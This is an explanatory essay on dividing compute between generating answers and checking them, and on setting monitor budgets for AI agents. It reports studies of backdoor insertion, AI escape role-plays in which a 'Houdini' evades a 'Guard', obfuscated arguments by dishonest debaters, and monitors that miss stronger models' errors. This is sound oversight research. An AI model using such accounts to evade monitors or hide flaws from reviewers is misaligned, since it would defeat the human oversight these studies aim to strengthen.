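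The formula therefore has to be applied to each task separately and the results averaged. In the example, suppose the 30% comes from two equal groups of tasks, one on which 60% of candidates are correct and one on which none are. With 32 units, one check per candidate solves 47% of tasks and three checks solve 49%, but the system submits a wrong answer on 44% of all tasks with one check and only 11% with three. On a task with no correct candidates, each extra candidate is another chance for a wrong answer to pass the checks.

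### The bound from false acceptances

Stroebl and colleagues identified this ceiling in 2024, showing that false acceptances limit what repeated attempts can achieve at any budget. They had models write at least 200 solutions to each task in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The exercises' ordinary unit tests served as the checker, and a much larger set of tests established which solutions were correct. Weaker models more often wrote solutions that passed the ordinary tests but failed the larger set. For some weak models, even the solutions that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of attempts could raise their accuracy to GPT-4o's.

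The best number of attempts is often small if a wrong answer does harm. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple mathematical model, using values measured on Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. Llama gets easy tasks right 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. After one rejection, the chance that the task is easy drops from 58% to 17%, and on a hard task, a solution that passes is correct only 37% of the time.

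With these values, the system should make at most two attempts if the harm from a wrong submission equals the benefit from a correct one, and only one if the harm is twice the benefit. If the harm is more than about five times the benefit, it shouldn't try at all. These limits apply even if attempts use no compute. In the measured data, when the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models that the paper plots. When the harm was lower, the best number varied a lot between models and was much higher for some.

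In a replication with 17 models, Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong answers are more likely to pass the HumanEval tests. The share that passed ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This need not contradict Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models produce more false acceptances, because they measured the share of accepted answers that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong answers that the tests accept.

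Both can be true because weak models write so many more wrong answers. For example:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 10% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that pass | 3% | 30% |
| Passing answers that are wrong | 21% | 3% |

(The numbers are invented, and every correct answer passes.) The strong model is the better choice here, but the tests catch a much smaller share of its mistakes.

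If the overseer gives scores, resetting the passing threshold may be enough to correct for a stronger overseen model. This isn't possible with a fixed set of unit tests, which has no threshold. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models passed more of the wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from its 8-billion-parameter version. After Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 passed more of the larger model's wrong answers.

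### How the split changes as the budget grows

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured how to divide a budget on 128 MATH problems. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the solutions, and a version of the same model that they had trained to check solutions acted as the overseer. A check could be twice as long as a solution, so S solutions with V checks each cost

C = S(1 + 2V).

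The system averaged the V scores for each solution and submitted the solution with the highest average. The alternative was to use the whole budget to generate solutions and submit the most common answer, without an overseer.

Voting was more accurate at small budgets. The overseer needed eight times as much compute to match it, and 128 times as much to improve on voting's best result by 3.8%. Checking eventually becomes more accurate because voting stops improving after about 128 solutions. The gains from checking were larger on hard problems. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, the overseer nearly doubled voting's success rate but used 256 times as much compute. An untrained overseer needed up to 16 times as much compute as a trained one to get the same result.

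Singhi and colleagues then varied the numbers of solutions and checks up to 128 each, found the best pair at every budget, and fitted

S ∝ C^0.57 and V ∝ C^0.39.

They conclude that the number of solutions should grow faster than V, the number of checks per solution. Most of the extra compute still goes to checking, because V applies to every solution. With 16 times the budget, the rule gives 4.9 times as many solutions and 2.9 times as many checks of each, or about 14 times as many checks in total.

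The exponents are also rough. They were 0.75 and 0.32 for a second model, and 0.69 and 0.43 for a third. Each of these pairs adds up to more than 1, so the total number of checks would eventually exceed the budget. The rule can describe the range that Singhi and colleagues tested, but it can't hold as the budget keeps growing.

The comparison changes when checking takes less compute. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a small model that reads a solution and returns a score without writing any reasoning. Scoring 32 solutions from a much larger model took 2% as much compute as writing them, whereas an overseer that reasoned about each solution once took over 150% as much. They compared four ways to answer the AIME 2025 problems.

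| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One solution | 51.9% |
| Most common answer of 32 | 66.6% |
| Highest-scoring solution of 32 | 60.8% |
| Votes and scores combined | 69.1% |

The score alone did worse than voting, but adding it to the vote improved the results with almost no extra compute. The combined method also beat the reasoning overseer at budgets up to the compute needed to generate about 35 solutions. At larger budgets, extra solutions added little and the reasoning overseer did better. Montgomery et al. and Singhi et al. thus agree that compute-heavy checks are worthwhile only once generating more solutions has stopped helping.

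### Choosing the split from a small pilot

Since the best split varies so much, Iyengar built a planner that chooses the split from measurements. The user collects a labelled pilot sample, typically with 32 candidates per task, and the overseer's verdicts. The planner uses this data to estimate how difficulty varies between tasks, how often the overseer makes each kind of error, and how strongly errors are correlated. It then predicts the result of every possible split, using the success formula extended to several models and correlated checks, and picks the split with the best predicted result.

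Iyengar tested the planner on tasks outside the pilot, using published answers and verdicts. In each setting, the version of the planner best suited to it came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best split in hindsight. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points somewhere:

| Rule | Where it did worst | Points below the best split |
|---|---|---|
| Use the most accurate model per unit of cost | MATH | 20.7 |
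| Divide the budget equally between models | MATH | 16.7 |
| Always use the strongest model | MATH | 12.7 |
| Follow Singhi and colleagues' exponents | MATH | 12.0 |
| Check every candidate nine times | GPQA | 3.8 |
| Use no overseer | Software agents | 3.6 |
| Use one fixed acceptance threshold | Software agents | 2.6 |
| Check every candidate once | GPQA | 2.6 |

Some of these failures have simple causes. On MATH, generating one answer with the strongest model takes more than the smallest budgets allow, so a system that always uses that model submits nothing at those budgets. The planner instead generates three answers with a small model and solves 36% of the problems. The rule based on Singhi and colleagues' exponents fails for the same reason, because Iyengar paired it with the strongest model. Singhi and colleagues had studied a single model, so this result doesn't refute their finding.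 The adapted rule slightly outperformed the planner in two settings.

Checking can do harm, as it did with the software agents, which worked on real issues in open-source projects. A language model served as the overseer and scored each fix for correctness. With only one attempt per issue, requiring a score of at least 0.5 lowered the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the overseer rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt to fall back on. The planner used no overseer for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

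The planner can choose a good split even when its predictions are poor, because an error that affects every split equally doesn't change their ranking. On MATH, its largest prediction error averaged 11 points, but its choices lost only 0.54 points. Ignoring correlation raised that loss to 1.69 points.

The MATH results come from a simulated overseer, although other results came from real tests and real language-model judges. The 0.02 to 0.8 range depends on using the right version of the planner. A version that assumed the same overseer error rates on every software issue lost 2.4 points, while choosing between versions automatically lost 0.56. The pilot also has to resemble the tasks and models in actual use.

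### When the check leads to a revision

So far, the overseer has only selected among finished answers. It can also describe what is wrong with an answer so that the overseen model can fix it. *Interaction Scaling* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested nine ways to split 10,000 tokens between writing a program, running its tests and reviewing the result. Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote and reviewed the programs, on 15 hard coding tasks.

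| Writing | Running tests | Reviewing | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 14 of 15 |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 14 of 15 |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 12 of 15 |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 12 of 15 |
| 33% | 34% | 33% | 10 of 15 |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 6 of 15 |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 2 of 15 |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 1 of 15 |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 1 of 15 |

Li and Shi conclude that most of the budget should go to writing. However, the writing share also limited the length of each writing call. At 10%, the model had 1,000 tokens per program, while a single attempt in another of the paper's tests averaged about 1,400, so many programs were probably cut off. The two worst splits also used the most tokens, around 9,400 per task compared with 3,100 for the best, which is consistent with repeated failed attempts.

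The sweep therefore shows that the overseen model needs enough of the budget to finish an answer, but it is much weaker evidence about how to divide the budget beyond that point. Raising the writing share from 50% to 80% made no difference, and neither did moving tokens between testing and reviewing while the writing share stayed at 40%.

Revision can also solve tasks on which every independent attempt fails, which selection can't do. With 20,000 tokens, independent attempts solved 86.7% of the tasks even when the real tests were used to pick the winner, because no attempt at the remaining tasks was correct. When the reviewer passed the test failures back for revision, the model solved all 15 tasks in each of three runs. The success formula doesn't cover this case, because feedback changes the chance that the next candidate is correct. But the model revised against the same tests that decided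 its score. An overseer with incomplete tests, or with only its own opinion, would give less reliable feedback.

### Why small budgets don't predict large ones

Many systems use best-of-N, which submits the highest-scoring candidate instead of accepting or rejecting each one. Generating more candidates can then reduce the chance of success. Suppose 30% of candidates are correct and the overseer scores them above 99% of wrong answers, but the other 1% are deceptive enough to outscore every correct answer. Best-of-N succeeds 91% of the time with 10 candidates, 50% with 100 and almost never with 1,000, because a large enough set nearly always contains a deceptive answer.

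Halder and Pehlevan, in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied a mathematical model of this problem, in which the judge's scoring rule may differ from the truth. More samples keep reducing the error if the two are close, but if they are far apart, the error can grow once the number of samples passes an optimum. They confirmed this pattern in experiments with language models. They also found that the advantage of sampling more shrinks as tasks get harder.

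A test at a small budget may not reveal which case applies. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why with the ROC curve, which here plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted. The paper considers a system that draws candidates for one question until a score passes a threshold. If s is the share of candidates accepted and a is the share both correct and accepted, the system's accuracy is a/s and it needs 1/s candidates on average. A loose threshold accepts almost everything and needs few candidates, so results at small budgets depend on how well the overseer recognizes the worst answers. A strict threshold needs more candidates, and the results then depend on whether the overseer gives its highest scores to correct answers.

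Two hypothetical overseers judge candidates of which 30% are again correct. At one threshold, both accept 50% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, which gives 68% accuracy and requires 4.5 candidates on average. They also behave identically at every looser threshold, so results at an average of 4.5 candidates or fewer can't distinguish them. Above this threshold, the first overseer's scores no longer help separate correct answers from wrong ones, so its accuracy stays at 68% however strict the threshold. The second overseer gives its highest scores only to correct answers. It reaches 100% accuracy at a threshold that accepts 40% of correct answers and no wrong ones, which requires 8.3 candidates on average.

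Dorner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Without further assumptions, results up to a given budget are compatible with accuracy eventually rising to 100% or falling to zero. Even if the ROC curve is concave, as it usually is, accuracy that is still rising might stop improving immediately or climb all the way to 100%. In their test on a grade-school mathematics question, different overseers gave similar results with few samples but very different results with many.

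The paper also proves that best-of-N eventually reaches the same accuracy as stopping at the first answer that scores above a threshold, but is less accurate when both use the same average compute.

The d′ measure doesn't solve the problem. If scores for correct and incorrect answers followed normal curves with equal spread, any overseer with a d′ above zero could approach 100% accuracy by using a strict enough threshold, because the highest scores would go almost entirely to correct answers. But a few deceptive answers with very high scores would make that prediction wrong while hardly changing the d′ measured at an ordinary threshold.

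A pilot helps because it measures the overseer's verdicts directly, but it needs enough high-scoring wrong answers to show how the overseer treats them. In Iyengar's forecasts for a simulated overseer that accepted or rejected answers, the success formula missed later results by 1.9 points on average, compared with 7.6 for a curve fitted to early success rates. When the system instead picked the software fix with the highest score, the fitted curve did better, missing by 1.6 points compared with 3.3 for the formula's best-of-N counterpart. Best-of-N forecasts depend heavily on the few highest scores, which a small pilot can't measure well.

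### Reconciling the advice

Much of the conflicting advice comes from studying different conditions. Singhi and colleagues' case for voting applies when the budget is small, checks take a lot of compute, and answers are easy to compare. Two correct bug fixes may have no line in common, so a system that writes code often can't count votes and needs an overseer or tests at a much smaller budget. Li and Shi's case for generation comes from budget splits that may have left too little for writing a complete program. Stroebl and colleagues' case for few attempts is strongest when a wrong submission does more harm than a missing one.

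Someone choosing a split can begin by comparing coverage with actual success on labelled tasks. If both are low, the overseen model isn't producing correct answers. More candidates may help, but tasks it never solves require a better model or feedback that improves the next attempt. If coverage is high and success is much lower, the overseer is failing to pick out the correct answers. With Llama-3-8B on MATH, for example, coverage reaches 98% after 10,000 attempts while voting stays near 43%. A method that could recognize the correct answers would help greatly there, while further attempts would add almost nothing.

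The kind of check needs testing as well as the amount of checking. On MATH-500, Iyengar found that submitting the answer with the highest combined score from many weak checkers succeeded 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for language-model judges that accepted or rejected each answer. On GPQA's science questions, this method succeeded only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single call to one of the judges.

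## Setting the overseer's budget when stakes vary or the overseen model is stronger

When an overseer watches an agent for rare harmful actions, the damage from missing one can range from a few minutes of lost work to the loss of a company's database. Shlegeris's argument about the budget per action does not determine how large that budget should be. That depends on how much damage a miss would do and how quickly the chance of a miss falls as the overseer thinks longer.

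### The marginal rule

The overseer should keep thinking until the last token cuts the expected loss by exactly its own price. To turn this into a number of tokens, suppose that false acceptance falls exponentially with the tokens c spent on a verdict:

false acceptance = F + R·exp(−c/k).

F is the false acceptance that remains at the overseer's ceiling, R is the part that deliberation can remove, and k is the decay scale, the number of tokens that cuts the removable part to 37% of its size. If a share b of actions is bad, each miss loses L dollars and a token costs p dollars, the expected cost per action is

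b·L·(F + R·exp(−c/k)) + p·c.

One more token lowers the expected loss by b·L·R·exp(−c/k)/k. Setting this equal to p gives the best budget,

c = k·log(b·L·R/(k·p)),

where log is the natural logarithm. If the fraction is below 1, even the first token costs more than it saves, and the best budget is zero.

In an invented example, 0.1% of actions are bad, the removable false-acceptance rate starts at 0.3 and decays exponentially with a scale of 2,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost $10. If the possible loss is below $67, the overseer shouldn't deliberate. A possible loss of $100 justifies about 800 tokens, and a loss of $10,000 justifies about 10,000. Above the $67 threshold, the budget grows with the logarithm of the stakes, so each tenfold rise in the possible loss adds only about 4,600 tokens.

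F doesn't appear in the formula for the budget, but it can account for most of the loss. If F is 5% and a miss loses $10,000, the errors that deliberation can't remove cost 50 cents per action, compared with 10 cents for tokens and 2 cents for the remaining removable errors. Halving F would save 25 cents per action, more than twice the token budget, so the operator should try to lower F before buying more thinking.

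### When errors fall more slowly

The logarithm comes from the assumption of exponential decline. If the removable error instead falls as A/c, where A is a constant, the best budget is

c = √(b·L·A/p),

which grows with the square root of the stakes. The table compares the two laws, with A chosen so that the removable false acceptance is 30% after 1,000 tokens.

| Loss from a miss | Exponential: best budget | Removable false acceptance left | 1/compute: best budget | Removable false acceptance left |
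|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 800 | 20% | 1,700 | 17% |
| $10,000 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 17,000 | 1.7% |
| $1,000,000 | 19,000 | 0.002% | 173,000 | 0.17% |

The diffusion model can produce either law. Errors fall roughly exponentially if every item has the same drift. If drift varies between items, the gap to the ceiling eventually shrinks as 1/t. In the earlier example with η = 0.5, the gap shrinks from 2.7 points after 16 units of time to 0.7 points after 64. With repeated scoring, error can fall even more slowly. If it falls as 1/√M with M rounds of scoring, like the variance in Buvanesh and colleagues' experiments, a hundredfold rise in the stakes justifies about 22 times the budget.

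An operator with high stakes therefore needs measurements at large budgets, where the laws' predictions diverge. These measurements are hard to make because they require many bad actions. Showing with 95% confidence that the false acceptance rate is below 0.2% would require the overseer to catch about 1,500 bad actions in a row.

The operator also has to estimate the loss, and underestimating it costs more than overestimating it. Under the exponential law, underestimating a large loss tenfold saves 4.6 cents of tokens per action but adds 18 cents of expected loss. Overestimating it tenfold adds 4.6 cents of tokens and reduces the expected loss by 1.8 cents.

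### Spending more where the stakes are higher

Suppose that 99% of actions could lose $100 and 1% could lose $10,000. The exponential rule gives about 800 tokens to each $100 action and 10,000 to each $10,000 action, which averages about 900. Using the same total compute to spend 900 tokens on every action would nearly double the removable expected loss, from 2 cents per action to 3.8 cents.

This requires a quick way to estimate the stakes, and the overseen model shouldn't control the estimate. The permissions a command needs and the files it touches are better guides than the agent's description of its actions.

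The formula depends only on the product of b and L, so an action that is twenty times as likely to be bad warrants as much extra thought as one that could do twenty times the damage. This is why cascades work. If 2% of the actions that a quick filter flags are bad, a $100 loss justifies about 6,800 tokens on each flagged action instead of 800.

False rejections affect the best budget most when the stakes are low. Suppose that each one costs $1 of someone's time, and that deliberation also lowers the false rejection rate from 5% toward zero, with the same decay scale. The best budget for a $100 loss then rises from 800 tokens to 2,800, because nearly every action is harmless and each harmless action could be wrongly rejected. For a $10,000 loss, the budget hardly changes.

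### When the verdicts train a model

When developers use verdicts as training labels, they must decide both how many to buy and how much to spend on each. A few wrong labels may do little harm if the model can learn the general pattern from the rest. Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested this tradeoff in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using notional prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a guess from a very small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B.

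A larger model, Llama-3 8B, trained on yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, first with the cheap labels and then with the costly ones. The best mix of the two depended strongly on the budget.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

At $257, a 90% share corresponds to about 1,200 cheap labels and 135 costly ones, with roughly half the money spent on each kind. The marginal rule for tokens also applies to labels. Cheap labels are the better buy until the model has learned most of what it can from them, and after that a dollar helps more when spent on the costly, correct ones.

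Mallen and Belrose also tried buying the expensive labels for the examples the model was least certain about after the cheap stage. At $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, which is hardly more than the variation between runs. At $65, adding two worked examples to the prompt helped more, raising accuracy from 70% to 75%.

Stronger models needed fewer labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with as few as ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's training service accepts. So a developer training a stronger model should lean towards fewer, better labels. But the high-quality labels in these experiments were correct by construction, while an overseer given more time to think will still make the errors it makes consistently.

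### How a stronger overseen model changes the curve

A stronger model's errors are harder to catch, but whether the overseer should think longer depends on how the accuracy curve has changed. If the overseer never catches the new errors, F rises and the best budget stays the same. If the removable part R doubles, the best budget in the exponential example rises by about 1,400 tokens. If the errors take four times as long to find, k rises to 8,000 tokens, and the best budget for a $10,000 loss rises from 10,000 tokens to 29,000. For a $100 loss it drops to zero, because even the first tokens now reduce the expected loss by less than they cost.

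*Variation in Verification* shows how large the overall change can be, though it doesn't separate these three effects. In it, 15 models judged one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the difference didn't arise just because the stronger model's errors came from harder problems. Nearly all the judges showed the same decline, so blind spots that the two Qwen models may share are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

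The weaker models' wrong answers more often contradicted themselves, contained an arithmetic slip or lacked a final answer. A judge can spot these flaws without solving the problem. In the paper's case studies, strong models instead made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

Judges rejected correct answers more often on hard problems, partly because they often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. In 39% of its false rejections on these problems, GPT-4o made a mistake in its own solution.

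A more capable judge helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65 as judges became more capable. GPT-4o also had little advantage over Qwen2.5-7B when a strong model had written the answers, because both missed many errors.

Even in thinking mode, two Qwen3 judges caught fewer errors as the overseen model got stronger. Unlike the other judges, they got better at catching errors as the problems became easier. The paper didn't vary how long they thought, so they might have caught more errors with a larger budget.

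### Oversight across a capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight depends on the difference in strength between the two sides. They varied the models' capability, not the overseer's thinking time. Language models played four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight, and each model received separate ratings for the two roles. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which

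chance that the Guard wins = 1/(1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400)).

Engels and colleagues then plotted these ratings against general ability, as measured by users' votes in a public comparison of chatbots. They used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points stronger in general ability, a gap at which the stronger model would win about 91% of direct contests.

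| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

These estimates assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one, and so on. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose that the Guard has a 400-point advantage in the game when general ability is equal, and that both sides gain one point in the game for each point of general ability. A single step across a 400-point gap then succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. With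 three equal steps, the overall success rate falls to 56%.

In debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters had no clear advantage. In the backdoor game, stronger attackers did better, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. The working backdoors were no better hidden than those of weaker attackers. Even the strongest attackers hardly exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards, so the 10% estimate presumably comes from extending the fitted lines to stronger models than those in the experiment.

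None of this shows how much extra thinking time, if any, makes up for a given capability gap. An operator who wants to know whether 10,000 more tokens can make up for a 200-point gap still has to run a compute sweep with the overseer checking the stronger model.

### More compute for a weak monitor

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which summarizes the ICML 2026 paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, comes closer to such a sweep. The overseer, or monitor, has to predict some property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task. OpenAI ran several monitors at different levels of reasoning effort, all watching GPT-5 Thinking. Monitors that reason predicted better at higher effort, including when a weak monitor watched a strong agent.

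The monitor was more accurate at a given effort when it could read the agent's chain of thought, and it also gained more from extra compute. The agent in this comparison was o4-mini, and the monitor saw either the agent's reasoning, only its actions and answer, or everything.

In the exponential example, faster improvement means a smaller k. If k falls from 2,000 tokens to 1,000, the best budget for a $10,000 loss drops from 10,000 tokens to 5,700, but the budget for a $100 loss rises from 800 to 1,100. Access to the agent's reasoning could therefore save compute on high-stakes actions and make it worthwhile to think a little longer about routine ones. But more text doesn't always help. Anthropic's auto mode did worse on overstepping when it could read the agent's messages and tool outputs. The chain of thought an agent uses to decide what to do may be better evidence of its intentions than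 its messages to users.

The overseen model's own reasoning budget also affects how easy it is to monitor. OpenAI trained a series of models spanning a hundredfold range of training compute and ran each at several reasoning efforts. At the same level of capability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model uses more compute to produce its answers, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them was clearly off the trend. The comparison also doesn't account for the longer wait for an answer.

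*Variation in Verification* makes a similar case for a weaker overseen model. On moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B started 10.3 points behind Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's mistakes. An operator might do better to move part of a strong model's budget to a weaker model and a good overseer.

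### The theoretical case for a small judge budget

Work on debate suggests that a judge might need very little compute, even to oversee much stronger models. In a debate, two strong models argue opposite sides of a question, and a person or weaker model decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved a precise version of this claim. The theorem concerns any yes-or-no question that a fixed procedure can settle in T steps, where a step may ask for human judgement on a text of length l. For every such question there is a debate that always reaches the right answer, in which

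- each honest debater runs for O(T log T) steps,
- the judge runs for O(l log T) steps,
- the judge asks for human judgement O(1) times.

O(·) means "at most a constant multiple of", so O(1) human judgements means no more than a fixed number, however long the procedure is. The honest debater wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

In the protocol, one debater writes out every step of the procedure, the other names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the question is whether every clause of a long contract is sound, a person has to read only the disputed clause. The theorem also requires cross-examination, in which the judge and the debaters can question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with one another. This makes it harder for a dishonest debater to adapt its story as it goes.

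People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so another theorem in the paper allows their answers to vary randomly. It also assumes that the procedure is K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probabilities of the human answers change by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kδ. The judge then needs O(K²) human judgements, and the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises this percentage.

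A constant number of samples can still be large. With K = 1, the judge in the published protocol draws about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement. The proof doesn't need tight constants, and a practical version might work with far fewer samples, but the theorem doesn't establish that a few would be enough.

The other assumptions are demanding too. The right answer must have a complete supporting argument that people could check step by step, and a debater must be able to write all of it out. The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions, the kind of error that sets the ceiling on an overseer's accuracy.

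The saving also applies only to the judge. The opposing debater still has to find the faulty step among all T steps, as an ordinary overseer would. This is worthwhile if the judge is a person whose time is expensive. If all the compute comes from one budget, debate only moves the work of finding errors from the judge to the debaters.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) makes the contrast even sharper with a newer theorem, which counts how many bits the judge must read. For a computation of a million elementary operations, 23 bits are enough. Twenty give the position of the alleged error, and the other three are the result and the two inputs of that operation. But the theorem assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't count the work of finding the error.

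### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (also available as audio from BlueDot Narrated) reports that when people tried debate with human debaters and judges, dishonest debaters could often build obfuscated arguments, in which the fatal error is very hard to locate. The researchers had no fix for these arguments.

Such an argument can be made about a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of these ten claims is false, but neither knows which. The honest debater has to guess, and guess again each time the dishonest one divides the chosen range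 into ten smaller ones. It will almost certainly choose a range without a factor at some point and lose.

The 2023 protocol avoids this problem by making the debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. In this example, the debater would have to list every possible factor, and the false step would be visible. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, the version that people can check may be far too long for a model to write, even if the version that another AI can check is short. Debaters then have to break the argument into parts and examine only some of them, which brings the problem back.

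*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a question a person can judge.

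In the prime-number example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 10% chance of being false. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it will probably pick a true claim, on which the estimator was off by only 10 percentage points. At the next level the error is about one point. Rewards depend on the size of the error, so the dishonest prover gains almost nothing.

The main theorem guarantees that an estimator can limit a dishonest prover's average reward using compute comparable to the prover's. "Comparable" here allows for a factor that grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the method suits arguments that divide into a few parts at a time.

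An honest prover is guaranteed a reward only if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's truth with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of 4, since many studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. The paper's guaranteed saving over writing out the full argument applies only when ρ is much smaller than q, so it excludes ordinary proofs, in which every step is essential. The protocol errs towards false rejection because it rejects unstable arguments even if they are correct.

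The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by how an earlier version defined stability. The result shows that obfuscation doesn't defeat every protocol that breaks arguments into parts, but much of the difficulty is now in finding stable arguments.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects to debate because it needs two equally capable models and a reason for one of them to be truthful. The paper instead uses a single untrusted model that must prove its result to the judge. This works if the result is robust, meaning it stays the same when a small share ε of the human judgements behind it changes. The judge then needs a number of human judgements roughly proportional to 1/ε. The idea resembles spot-checking. If a false result requires at least 1% of 10,000 judgements to be wrong, 300 random checks will expose it 95% of the time.

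Chen and colleagues argue that many tasks are robust or can be made so, for example by asking several people each question. They also cite a proof that no such method can work for every computation, because a result may depend on every judgement. A search for backdoors has this difficulty. If one line in 10,000 is malicious, 300 random checks will miss it 97% of the time. Asking several people about each line wouldn't help much, because the judgements about the malicious line would still be a tiny share of the total.
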